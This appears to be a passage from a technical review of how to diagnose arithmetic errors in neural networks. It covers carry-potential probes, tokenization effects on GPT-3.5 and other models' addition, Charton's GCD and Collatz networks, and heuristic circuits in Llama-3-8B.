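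The researchers also tried to correct the model's errors. They trained one probe to read the last digit of the column's own sum from the network's state, and another to read the carry potential. When no carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential could account for the digit the model had written, they replaced that digit. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%.

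To see which reading was less reliable, the researchers replaced each one separately with the true value, without the 0.1 margin. Using the true carry gave 96.0% correct digits, while using the true column sum gave 90.5%. This is good evidence that carrying is the weaker step. The successful corrections are weaker evidence of how the network carries, because a probe that read the correct digit directly achieved 89.1%, nearly as high as the two probes together, and outperformed them on Qwen3-8B. The network evidently retains some information about the correct digit when it writes the wrong one, but that information need not take the form of a carry potential.

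### A sum that separates two explanations

An investigator can use the formula to calculate how much the noise model's predictions differ from those of the one-digit lookahead hypothesis, in which the network estimates a carry from the next column alone. The table shows the predicted error rates for the first digit when σ is 0.05. The tens digits are 4 and 5 in every row except the last, where they sum to 10.

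| Sum | Carry potential | One-digit lookahead | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 251 = 391 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 144 + 254 = 398 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% |
| 145 + 255 = 400 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 148 + 259 = 407 | 1.07 | 50% | 8% |
| 150 + 251 = 401 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

The most useful comparison is between the first two rows. The lookahead hypothesis predicts the same error rate for both, even if the model is biased toward carrying or not carrying. The noise model predicts more than nine times as many errors at 0.98 (34.5%) as at 0.91 (3.6%). A hundred sums of each type would be more than enough to detect this difference.

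The test is harder if the network is noisier. With a σ of 0.25, the noise model predicts error rates of about 36% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.98. An investigator would need several hundred sums of each type to detect that difference reliably.

The experiments by Baeumel and colleagues on sums whose tens digits add up to 9 allow a rough comparison of the noise model with the lookahead hypothesis. The lookahead hypothesis predicts 50% accuracy on the first digit. If the ones digits are random, the noise model with a σ of 0.05 predicts 76% when no carry arrives from the ones column and 68% when one does. Mistral-7B scored 71% and 77% in these two cases, and Gemma-7B scored 86% and 81%. All four scores are closer to the noise model's predictions, even though its σ comes from a different network and a different kind of sum. But the scores are averages over all the ones digits, so they do not show whether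 the errors cluster around a potential of 1.

### Between a slip and a bug

If the noise model is right, carry errors fit neither of the usual categories, slips and procedural bugs. They occur near whole-number carry potentials and usually have a predictable size, one too high or one too low. Ordinary slips would not be so concentrated in a narrow range of carry potentials. But the errors are less predictable than those of a procedural bug, because the potential alone doesn't determine whether a particular sum will fail.

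The error rate at a given potential also doesn't show whether the same sums keep failing. A rate of 34% at 0.98 could mean that every such sum fails about a third of the time, or that a third of the sums always fail and the rest never do. Only repeated sampling can distinguish these cases. In the first case, taking the most common of 15 independent answers would reduce the error rate from 34% to about 10%. In the second case, it would make no difference, and the investigator should look for what the failing sums have in common.

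## How tokenization can imitate or hide an algorithm

The tokenizer may split failing sums in the same places. A column-by-column diagnosis treats a number as separate digits, but many language models read and write tokens of up to three digits, so an error that arises at the edge of a token can look like a fault in adding or carrying.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes, starting from the left. Commas are separate tokens, so adding them in the usual places makes the groups start from the right. The table shows both groupings for 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536.

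| | No commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry. Without commas, the answer's groups don't line up with the groups above. The first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1,182, and a carry from the next groups makes 1,183. Only 118 fits in the answer's first token, so the model has to write the leftover 3 at the start of the second. *IGC* (2025) explains that grouping from the left makes a digit's place value depend on the length of the number. The token 830 stands for 8,300,000 here, but in 83020 it would stand for 83,000.

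### GPT-3.5 and the fourth digit

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, giving it eight solved examples. It got 75.6% right when the numbers were written without commas and 97.8% when they were written with them. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%.

They then gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 sums, this time controlling the length of the answer. In 900 of them, the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers, and the model got about 94% right without commas. In the other 400, the answer was one digit longer, as in the example above, and accuracy fell to 8.25%.

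An answer is longer than the numbers being added only when the leftmost column produces a carry. Commas do not remove that carry, yet with commas the model got 98% of all 1,300 sums right. An investigator who looked only at columns would probably misdiagnose the errors made without commas as a procedural bug in which the model cannot carry into a new column.

Of the 367 wrong answers, two were invalid or had the wrong length. In the other 365, the first three digits were always right and the fourth (the leftover 3 in the example) was always wrong. Some of the next three digits were occasionally wrong too.

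One algorithm that might explain these errors adds the groups correctly but loses the leftover digit. It would write 118, then 153 (from 208 + 945 = 1,153), then 6, giving 1181536. This answer is one digit too short, but GPT-3.5 almost never wrote an answer of the wrong length. It seems to have kept a place for the digit and filled it almost at random. Random guessing would be right in about 40 of 400 sums, and the model was right in 33.

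The model's token probabilities also suggest that it was guessing. Singh and Strouse measured the spread of these probabilities by entropy, which is 2.30 for an even choice among ten tokens and 0.69 for an even choice between two. On these sums the entropy was at least 2.06, even when the model got the answer right. In 49.6% of the failures, the correct token was among the five most probable. The model always wrote its most probable token, so in a failure the correct token was one of the other nine, and pure guessing would put it in the top five 4/9 of the time, or 44%. The model therefore had at most slight information about the missing digit.

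### Separators and extra tokens

Besides changing how digits are grouped, commas make large numbers look more familiar and add tokens, which give the network more passes in which to compute. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations.

To test the effect of familiarity, they replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs. Few people write 8#302#080, but the model did about as well with these separators as with commas. To test the effect of extra tokens, they put separators between the left-aligned groups, as in 830,208,0, and separately added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Both changes left accuracy far below that with right-aligned groups. The left-aligned commas are an imperfect control, however, because 830,208,0 is an odd way to write a number, and GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" such numbers by adding zeros at the end.

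Separators can also affect a model without changing how digits are grouped into tokens. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested models on 336 arithmetic problems with numbers in different formats. Some models were as accurate or slightly more accurate with ordinary commas, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly with any separators. Gemini reads each digit as a separate token with or without commas, so grouping cannot explain its errors.

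With an open model, an experimenter can avoid separators by feeding in the tokens directly. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. The model normally reads 8492079913 as 849, 207, 991, 3. Splitting the numbers from the right instead, as in 8, 492, 079, 913, raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. Familiarity cannot explain this gain, because the model had not seen numbers split this way in training.

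The result complicates the idea that the groups in the input and the answer have to line up. Zheng and colleagues found that models usually write in their normal tokens however the input is tokenized. If Llama did so here, it still grouped its answers from the left, and right-aligned input helped even though the groups in its answers often didn't match those in the input.

### Systematic computation or mismatched format

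Singh and Strouse note that cognitive scientists often treat stereotyped errors as evidence of systematic processing. They call the fourth-digit pattern "highly suggestive of some underlying algorithm", rather than of loose comparison with similar sums from training. The pattern is evidence against loose comparison, which would be unlikely to get the first three digits right and the fourth wrong in all 365 failures.

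But only the position of the error is regular, and the tokenizer largely determines that position. The wrong digit itself is close to random, whereas a bug in the procedure would produce a predictable one. The errors therefore suggest that GPT-3.5 computed most of the digits systematically, but they don't show that it followed a flawed rule for addition.

The position of the errors also supports this reading. Of the 400 sums with longer answers, 100 had eight digits in the answer and 300 had nine. The fourth digit, which starts the second token, is in the ten-thousands column of an eight-digit answer and the hundred-thousands column of a nine-digit answer. The error stayed at the fourth digit in both groups, whereas a fault in one column would have stayed in that column.

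Another test is to have the model change the format itself. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 rewrite each problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when they supplied the commas, so it could add these numbers. Using commas only in the answer helped less, which suggests that the model also needed the digits in the problem to be in right-aligned groups.

An experimenter could also separate the two readings by adding a leading zero to each number. The example becomes 08302080 + 03529456, with groups 083, 020, 80 and 035, 294, 56, which line up with the answer's groups, 118, 315, 36, without any separators. If the problem is the format, the fourth digit should now usually be right. But the zero might also help a model that cannot carry into a new column, because that column now exists. The experimenter should therefore also test two leading zeros on each number. The new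 column would still exist, but the groups would be 008, 302, 080 and 003, 529, 456, so an answer without leading zeros would again be out of line. The error should then return if the format caused it, but not if the cause was a carrying bug.

### Carries between tokens

Tokenization can also hide a carrying problem. Singh and Strouse found no clear relation between GPT-3.5's accuracy and the number of carries in a sum, after excluding the sums without commas whose answers were longer. This seems to be evidence against any column-by-column algorithm.

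A sum of two nine-digit numbers can have up to nine carries, but with right-aligned groups, at most two of them cross from one three-digit group to another. If a model adds reliably within groups but often makes mistakes when carrying between them, the total number of carries will predict its errors poorly.

The remaining errors suggest that GPT-3.5 had this problem. With commas, it got 25 of the 1,300 sums wrong. Of these errors, 24 were off by one, all in the last digit of a token, which is the digit that a carry from the next token would change. Without commas, it got 56 wrong out of the 900 sums with ordinary-length answers. Of these errors, 53 were off by one, all but two of them in the last digit of a token. Llama made similar errors on six-digit sums when a carry had to pass from the second token to the first.

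The probabilities for these errors are very different from those for the fourth digit. The correct token was always the second most probable, and the entropy was about 0.45, which indicates a near-tie between two neighbouring numbers. When GPT-3.5 got such sums right, the entropy was only about 0.03. A single wrong digit can therefore come from either a guess among ten digits or a close decision about a carry.

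These results are from 2023 models, and the effect of grouping varied even among those. It was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models can better overcome the effect of tokenization and that GPT-4 Turbo was probably smaller, but OpenAI had not published the models' sizes.

### Shifts of one token in longer sums

Bie and colleagues found related effects in the newer models they tested on sums of up to 100 digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. At those lengths, every token has three digits, whereas numbers of other lengths end with a token of one or two digits.

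This effect is different from the fourth-digit error. When two random numbers have the same length, their sum is one digit longer about 60% of the time, whether they have 30 digits or 31. The digit groups in the answer are therefore misaligned with those in the inputs equally often at both lengths, so only the short token at the end can explain the difference.

Bie and colleagues also checked whether misalignment errors, in which a model seems to shift one number sideways before adding, rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. The errors followed this cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all appear to use three-digit tokens, but not in the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use single-digit tokens. Anthropic and Google do not publish every tokenizer, so the researchers inferred some from token counts. The count rose by one for every three digits with Claude and by one for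 every digit with Gemini.

The size of the shift also depended on the tokenizer. It was most often three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models. Both are shifts of exactly one token, although they look like different bugs when measured in digits. The direction of the shift may have another cause. All the models except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the second number to the right, as if it were the shorter one. Bie and colleagues suggest that this is because people usually write the longer number first.

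Models with single-digit tokens still made misalignment errors, and made more of them overall than models with longer tokens. A 60-digit number takes 60 single-digit tokens but only 20 three-digit ones, so longer tokens may make it easier to keep track of position. But the models also differ in training and size, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of tokenization.

Developers have not settled on one way to group digits into tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured token counts for two Claude models in September 2026. As the researchers lengthened a number one digit at a time, the count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and at every third digit after that, as it would if the models still grouped digits from the left. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose tokenizer groups digits from the right, and cites Singh and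 Strouse's results as the reason.

### Different tokens set different tasks

A model that writes 578 as one token needs all three digits at once, while a model that writes one digit per token needs only the 5 at first. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that the two kinds of model therefore learn fundamentally different arithmetic tasks. If their errors differ, the cause may be the task rather than how well each model learned to add.

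*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) tested this by training small networks from scratch on three-digit addition, varying the input and output tokenization independently. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best versions of each network.

| Tokens read | Tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
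| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a network's output tokens determine how well it learns, while its input tokens matter little. They base this mainly on training runs in which networks with the same kind of output token learned in similar ways. The accuracies in the table fit this conclusion less well, because among networks that output whole numbers, those given single digits as input did much better than those given whole numbers.

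Their probes of the networks' internal states are stronger evidence for the conclusion. In networks that wrote single digits, the probes could read the digit the network was about to write but hardly any of the later ones. In networks that wrote whole numbers, the probes could read all three digits. The networks wrote each number backwards, starting with the ones, so they never had to look ahead for a carry. When Baeumel and colleagues retrained the networks with the digits in the usual order, the probes could partly read the second digit in those that wrote single digits, presumably because its column could send a carry to the first.

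Few researchers take these differences into account. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 stated how the models split numbers into tokens, and 83 compared models with different number tokenization without mentioning the difference.

Singh and Strouse thought the ideal experiment would be to train the same model several times with different number tokenization. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, came close by training models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizers, including some that grouped digits from the right. But Meister studied general effects, such as how well the models predicted text and code, and did not analyse addition errors. The tokenizers also differed in how their vocabularies were built, which may explain some of the apparent benefits of grouping digits from the right.

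### A protocol for ruling tokenization in or out

The investigator should start by giving the same model the same sums with the digits grouped differently. With an open model, the investigator can move the token boundaries directly, as Zheng and colleagues did. With a closed model, the investigator can try several separators and also test them with left-aligned groups. A fault in the addition procedure should produce the same errors in the same columns under every grouping. If errors disappear or move with the boundaries, tokenization is at least part of the cause.

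The model should answer without writing out its working, because writing it out would let the model regroup the digits. The nearly perfect models that Mohsenvand tested could have done this, since they had up to 32,768 tokens per problem.

Comparing the two sets of answers sum by sum is better than calculating their error consistency. GPT-3.5's accuracies of 75.6% without commas and 97.8% with them are so far apart that kappa could not exceed 0.13, even if every sum it got wrong with commas was also wrong without them. The few errors that remain after regrouping are the most useful for diagnosing the procedure.

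The next step is to look for the same error pattern in models with other tokenizers. *Close enough?* did this for multiplication. When Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that uses single-digit tokens, wrote a wrong tens digit, the digit was odd or even like the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Gemma-4-E2B also uses single-digit tokens, but its wrong tens digits matched only 44.0% of the time, so single-digit tokens are not enough to produce the pattern. Llama-3.2-3B normally uses longer tokens, and it did not show the pattern when added spaces forced it to use single digits. However, Gemma and Llama each got fewer than 30% of the problems right, so they may have been guessing too often for any pattern to show.

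Finally, the investigator should record each error by its position in the token as well as by its column. This requires answers of several lengths, because a column always falls at the same place in a token when the answers are all the same length. When a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, the thousands digit comes first in its token in a seven-digit answer, in the middle in an eight-digit answer and last in a nine-digit answer. If errors stay in the thousands column at all three lengths, they probably come from the addition procedure. If they instead stay in the last digit of a token, their column will change with the answer's length.

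## Networks whose errors expose an exact but incomplete rule

Diagnoses have been much clearer for small networks trained on a single mathematical task than for language models. In two studies, a short rule predicts almost all of the networks' answers, including most of the wrong ones.

Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained transformers, the design behind most language models, to find the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. The networks learned only this task. Each training example gave two random numbers between 1 and a million and the correct answer. Charton trained separate networks on numbers written in different bases. Each digit was one token in every base, so the grouping of digits into tokens could not cause errors.

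### Three rules for the greatest common divisor

Three rules describe the answers:

1. The network gives a single answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same greatest common divisor.
2. The divisors it gets right are products of the prime numbers that divide the base.
3. For any pair, it answers with the largest of these learned divisors that divides the true one.

The base-10 network had learned the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the products of these with 5 and 25. The greatest common divisor of 516 (12 × 43) and 732 (12 × 61), for example, is 12, which is not on this list because it has a factor of 3. The largest divisor of 12 on the list is 4, so the rules predict 4. In a test with about 1,000 pairs for each divisor, the network answered 4 for essentially every pair whose greatest common divisor was 12.

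The rules predict different errors in different bases:

| Greatest common divisor | Answer in base 2 | Answer in base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 32 | 32 | 16 |

Charton's explanation is that a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by the prime factors of the base. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 5, and the last two show whether it is divisible by 4. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. Charton adds that the networks learned only what the last two digits can show. That limit fits the base-210 network, which learned to recognise multiples of 4 but not of 8. It doesn't fit the base-10 network, which learned to recognise multiples of 8 and 16, because those tests require the last three and four digits.

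### Deriving accuracy from the rules

The rules also explain why accuracy varies so much with the base. If two large numbers are chosen at random, the probability that their greatest common divisor is *k* is

6 / (π²*k*²)

This probability is 61% for 1, 15% for 2 and 0.4% for 12. Adding up the probabilities of all the divisors on a network's list gives its expected accuracy. The table compares these expected accuracies with the scores Charton measured. For base 210, the calculation assumes that the network learned everything that can be worked out from the last two digits and nothing more.

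| Base | Divisors up to 100 answered correctly | Accuracy expected from the rules | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 13 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 30 | 27 | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| 31 | 2 | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| 210 | 32 | 95.3% | 95.5% |

The measured scores come from the best of six networks, which may partly explain why they are all slightly higher. A later tutorial, *Int2Int* (2025), repeats the base-10 experiment and gets 84.6%.

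The rules fit better than Charton's comparison suggests. The paper's appendix gives a theoretical accuracy of 88.6% for base 10, but its formula for bases with more than one prime factor is wrong. Adding the probabilities directly removes nearly all of the apparent gap between theoretical and measured accuracy.

The scores alone would have been misleading. Since 31 is prime, the base-31 network had learned only the divisors 1 and 31, and it got 61% of random pairs right mostly by answering 1. The base-30 network got only 27 of the first 100 divisors right, even though it scored 94.7%.

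### Learning one divisor at a time

The rules held throughout training, while the list of learned divisors grew in sudden steps. When a network learned a new power of a prime, it also learned the products of that power and the divisors already on its list. The next table shows this for base 30, along with the answers the rules predict for three divisors at each stage. An epoch is 300,000 training examples.

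| Stage | Correct divisors up to 100 | Answer for 75 | Answer for 72 | Answer for 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 17 | 15 | 36 | 18 |
| 25 learned, around epoch 50 | 21 | 75 | 36 | 18 |
| 8 learned, around epoch 220 | 25 | 75 | 72 | 18 |
| 27 learned, around epoch 660 | 27 | 75 | 72 | 54 |

With very large bases, some networks eventually learned primes that do not divide the base. One base-1,000 network showed no apparent improvement for 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with a greatest common divisor of 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% in five epochs. It soon learned the multiples of 3 expected from the rules, such as 6, 12 and 15, which brought its total from 13 correct divisors to 22.

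Charton also changed the training data so that small numbers appeared as often as large ones. The networks learned many more divisors, up to 73 of the first 100, and their remaining errors still followed the first and third rules. The best network answered 1 when the greatest common divisor was 29, and 27 when it was 81.

### Two explanations of the same answers

At least two algorithms fit the three rules. A network might compute the largest common divisor it can test for. Or it might sort pairs into groups, such as "both numbers divisible by 4, but not both by 8 or by 5", and give the most common correct answer for each group. The pairs in that group have greatest common divisors of 4, 12, 28, 36 and so on. Of these, 4 is the smallest and by far the most common, so both algorithms predict 4.

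Charton distinguished them by training networks on data in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common. If a network computed the largest divisor it could test for, it should still answer 4 for pairs such as 516 and 732. But a base-10 network mostly answered 44, which divides neither number, for such pairs at one point in training, 4 an epoch later, and 44 again two epochs after that. The groups stayed the same, but training no longer favored one member of a group as the answer, which supports the second candidate.

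Accuracy on random pairs changed sharply for the same reason. It fell from 81% to 6% in one epoch, when the network began answering 11 or 19 instead of 1 for the group of divisors that contains 1, 3, 7 and 9. The number of divisors the network got right stayed at 14.

In base 1,000, this training eventually made the rules fail. At one stage the network gave 18 different answers to pairs in a single group, none more than 13% of the time. It later got 95 of the first 100 divisors right, more than any network whose errors the rules describe. Greater accuracy did not always make errors harder to explain, though, since networks trained with a milder adjustment, which left small divisors more common than large ones, got 91 right and still followed the rules.

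### A loop that stops too early

In Charton's first task, every common divisor below 100 is a possible answer for a huge number of pairs, so there are few answers to learn. In *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton describes a harder task, in which almost every input has its own answer, from a November 2025 study with Ashvni Narayanan.

The task comes from the Collatz sequence, which applies one of two operations to a whole number. If the number is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3, add 1 and halve the result. A "long step" starts from an odd number *n* and has two loops:

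- Apply the odd-number operation until the result is even. Let *k* be the number of times this takes.
- Halve the result until it is odd again. Let *k*′ be the number of halvings.

Starting from 11, the first loop gives 17 and then 26, so *k* is 2. One halving gives 13, so *k*′ is 1. In general, the result is

((3/2)^*k* × (*n* + 1) − 1) / 2^*k*′

The arithmetic is simple once the two loop lengths are known, but they vary from one number to the next.

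Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. The scores clustered around a few values because the networks learned one pair of loop lengths at a time. Each network got right more than 99% of the numbers whose pair it had learned and fewer than 1% of the rest.

The proportion of odd numbers with a particular *k* and *k*′ is 1/2^(*k* + *k*′), so the expected scores follow directly:

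| Loop lengths (*k*, *k*′) learned | Expected accuracy | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | Base 3: 24.8% |
| The above and (2, 1) | 37.5% | Base 11: 37.3% |
| The above and (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.3% | Base 5: 55.4% |
| The above and (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.9% | Base 27: 71.4% |

The correct answer is always odd, because the second loop stops only at an odd number. The first clue to the errors was that about 25% of the base-27 network's answers were even. These made up 88% of its errors, but if the network had been guessing whenever it failed, only about half of its wrong answers should have been even.

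The researchers then divided each wrong answer by the correct one. In odd bases, the result was an exact power of two (2, 4 or 8) for about 70% of errors. In these cases, the network had done the first loop correctly but stopped halving too early.

For example, 53 leads to 80 after one odd-number operation. Four halvings then give 40, 20, 10 and 5, the correct answer. When *k* is 1, the base-27 network has learned second loops of up to three halvings. It treats any longer loop as if it had three, so the learned rule gives 10 for 53. For a number with a *k* of 1 that needs six halvings, the answer would be eight times too large.

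The network had learned second loops of at most two halvings when *k* was 2, and at most one when *k* was 3 or 4. Given these limits, the rule predicts that 21.9% of all answers should be too large by an exact power of two, and the measured figure was 21.6%. The rule accounts for these errors and for the 71.4% of answers that were correct, which together make up 93% of the base-27 network's answers.

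This is strong evidence of a procedural bug, because the rule predicts both which numbers the network gets wrong and every digit of its wrong answers. A random error in an answer of around 12 decimal digits would almost never produce exactly twice the correct value.

Short loops are the most common in random numbers, so the networks might have failed on long ones just because they saw fewer examples. The researchers tested this by making first loops of different lengths equally common in training. The networks in odd bases still didn't learn the long loops, and they got almost nothing right.

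### Near misses and other errors

The same fault is harder to recognize in even bases, where the last digit shows whether a number is odd. The networks learned that the correct answer is always odd, so when the loop stopped too early, they usually gave an odd number very close to the even one that the rule predicts. In base 26, most of these answers differed from an exact power-of-two multiple by 1, 13 or 169. In roughly another fifth of the errors, the network left off the last digit, making the answer about 26 times smaller. Accepting only exact multiples would explain about 3% of the base-26 network's errors, but allowing for these two changes raises the figure to 81%.

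Other errors came from cutting the first loop short. The base-26 network had learned first loops of up to six steps, and it failed on all 1,545 test numbers that needed more. In about four-fifths of these cases, it answered as if *k* were 6 and *k*′ were 1. For 127, which has a *k* of 7, the correct answer is 1,093, but this rule gives 728.5. The rule never gives a whole number for such inputs, so it can only approximate the network's answer.

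The best networks made a different kind of error. The base-24 network got 243 of 100,000 numbers wrong, nearly all with a long first loop. It never succeeded when *k* was 11 or more, and it got 43% right when *k* was 10. About 93% of its wrong answers were within 3% of the correct value, and 46% were within 0.1%, so most were not off by the factor of 2 or 2/3 that cutting a loop short would produce.

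In one of these answers, eight of the ten base-24 digits were correct:

| | Digits in base 24 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, **3**, **20**, 2, 20, 1 |
| Network's answer | 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, **8**, **8**, 2, 20, 1 |

The two numbers differ by about one part in nine million. The network seems to have done nearly the whole calculation, including the loops, and then got the middle digits wrong. The rule for loop lengths explains why this network tends to fail on numbers with long first loops, but it cannot explain why the network wrote 8 and 8 instead of 3 and 20. Across all the bases, the researchers could explain over 90% of errors by wrong loop lengths.

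### A rule for the answers and the computation inside

Both studies examine only the network's inputs and outputs. Their rules give the answer for each input, but networks with different internal computations could follow the same rules. For the pair 516 and 732, one network might test each number separately for divisibility by 4, while another might have memorised that the endings 16 and 32 go with the answer 4. If the two methods agreed on every pair of endings, no test of their answers could distinguish them.

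Charton calls the method a sieve, in which the network separates multiples of one prime after another. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites the result as showing that transformers identify the prime factors of the base from the last digits of each number. This is a plausible explanation of the answers, but Charton did not examine the networks' internal computations to check whether they used those digits. Charton also got similar results from LSTMs and GRUs, two older designs that process a sequence one item at a time. In base 31, for example, they learned only two divisors. These networks pass information between digits quite differently from transformers, so learning the same divisors does not imply the same internal steps.

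A transformer can also find common divisors without using last digits. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent write a network's internal settings directly, without training. The network repeatedly replaces the larger number with the difference between the two, a version of Euclid's algorithm. From 732 and 516 it gets 516 and 216, then 300 and 216, and eventually 12 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 12. It correctly solved every test problem with three-digit numbers.

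Charton's base-10 network and this one give the same answer for any pair whose greatest common divisor is 20. Only errors such as answering 4 when the greatest common divisor is 12 distinguish them. A sieve makes fewer of these errors as it learns more divisors. If it had learned every divisor up to 999, it would match Euclid's algorithm on all three-digit numbers and make no errors there that could reveal its method.

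Trained networks can also produce the same correct answers with different algorithms. *Clustering and Alignment* describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. The transformers learned one of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza.

Even when a simple formula fits the answers almost perfectly, a network may not calculate the formula's intermediate values in order. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a particular digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. If *D* is the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right, the answer is

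⌊*N* / *B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*

where "mod *B*" means the remainder after dividing by *B*. The networks got 99.83% of new combinations of number and base right. Probes could also read the quotient *N*/*B*^*D* from the network's internal state where it processed *D*. It would have been natural to conclude that the network calculated the quotient there and used it to produce the answer.

Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing the information that passed from that position to the answer with the corresponding information from another problem. If this information had included the quotient, changing *N* or *B* in the other problem should have affected the answer, but neither change did. When only *D* differed, the network switched to the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The connection evidently carried the position of the requested digit, not the quotient. A wider search suggested that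 the network mostly kept information about *N*, *B* and *D* separate until late, where it produced the answer.

It is even less clear how the Collatz networks work internally. Both loop lengths can be read from the last digits of *n* in binary; *k*, for example, is the number of 1s at the end. The researchers therefore considered whether networks first convert their input to binary. But when they trained transformers just to convert numbers between bases, only 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases such as base 4 to base 2. In an odd base, even telling whether a number is odd requires all its digits. The base-27 network nevertheless sorted numbers by their binary endings, and the researchers do not know how.

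Finding the binary ending in a network's internal state would not show that the network uses it. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on a single Collatz operation with numbers in base 8. A probe could read the remainder after dividing *n* by 16, which corresponds to the last four binary digits, perfectly from both the trained network and a network with random settings. In base 8 the last two digits determine this remainder, so a probe can read it from any network that preserves the digits and their positions. Showing which information a network uses requires interventions on its internal state, as in Darade and Thorat's experiment.

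### Why these networks are easier to diagnose

Each of these networks learned one task from examples with correct answers. Charton suggests that training only on correct answers may be why the Collatz networks so rarely produced unrelated numbers. A language model, by contrast, learns from text on many subjects, including mistaken sums and several methods for the same calculation. When it gives a wrong answer, it may have used a faulty method, recalled the answer to a similar problem or misread the question.

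The investigators could also generate 100,000 new test problems, choose how often each kind appeared in training, and retrain the network. This is how Charton found that the answer for each group of pairs depended on how common the different divisors were. An investigator studying a commercial language model usually cannot see or change its training data.

Number theory then supplied the right way to sort the errors. Charton knew in advance that it made sense to group pairs by their greatest common divisor, and knew how common each divisor should be. For the Collatz task, the researchers first noticed that each network succeeded on numbers with certain binary endings, and then proved that these endings determine both loop lengths. Without knowing this connection, an investigator could still have seen that many of the base-27 network's answers were exactly two, four or eight times too large,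 but would have had more trouble predicting which numbers would cause those errors.

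## What errors a collection of heuristics produces

A single rule predicted almost every digit of the wrong answers from the greatest-common-divisor and Collatz networks. Errors from a collection of heuristics would be harder to predict, but they would still form patterns, some of which look like errors from one faulty procedure.

### How the heuristics answer 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics". They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They used only problems whose operands and answers are each a single token for the model.

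They first looked for the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. While the model processed 226 − 68, they replaced the activity of one part with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In Llama-3-8B, a few parts copy the two numbers and the operation to the position where the model produces its answer. Neurons in the middle and later layers then raise the scores of possible answers.

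To check that they had found the important parts, which they call a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average activity over all arithmetic problems. They measured the right answer's score as a fraction of the highest score, and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

where "nothing" is the result when every part has its average activity. A circuit that works as well as the whole model has a faithfulness of 1. Llama-3-8B's circuit averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. The test used only problems the model had solved, so the figure describes how well the circuit explains right answers, not errors.

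About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Many of them follow recognizable rules:

- **Range:** the neuron responds when one of the numbers or the result is in a certain range, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** it responds when a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 3 after division by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** it responds to numbers with, say, a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the ones place.

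Some neurons also respond to pairs of equal numbers and can promote the answer 0 in subtraction, while others promote a few unrelated answers in division.

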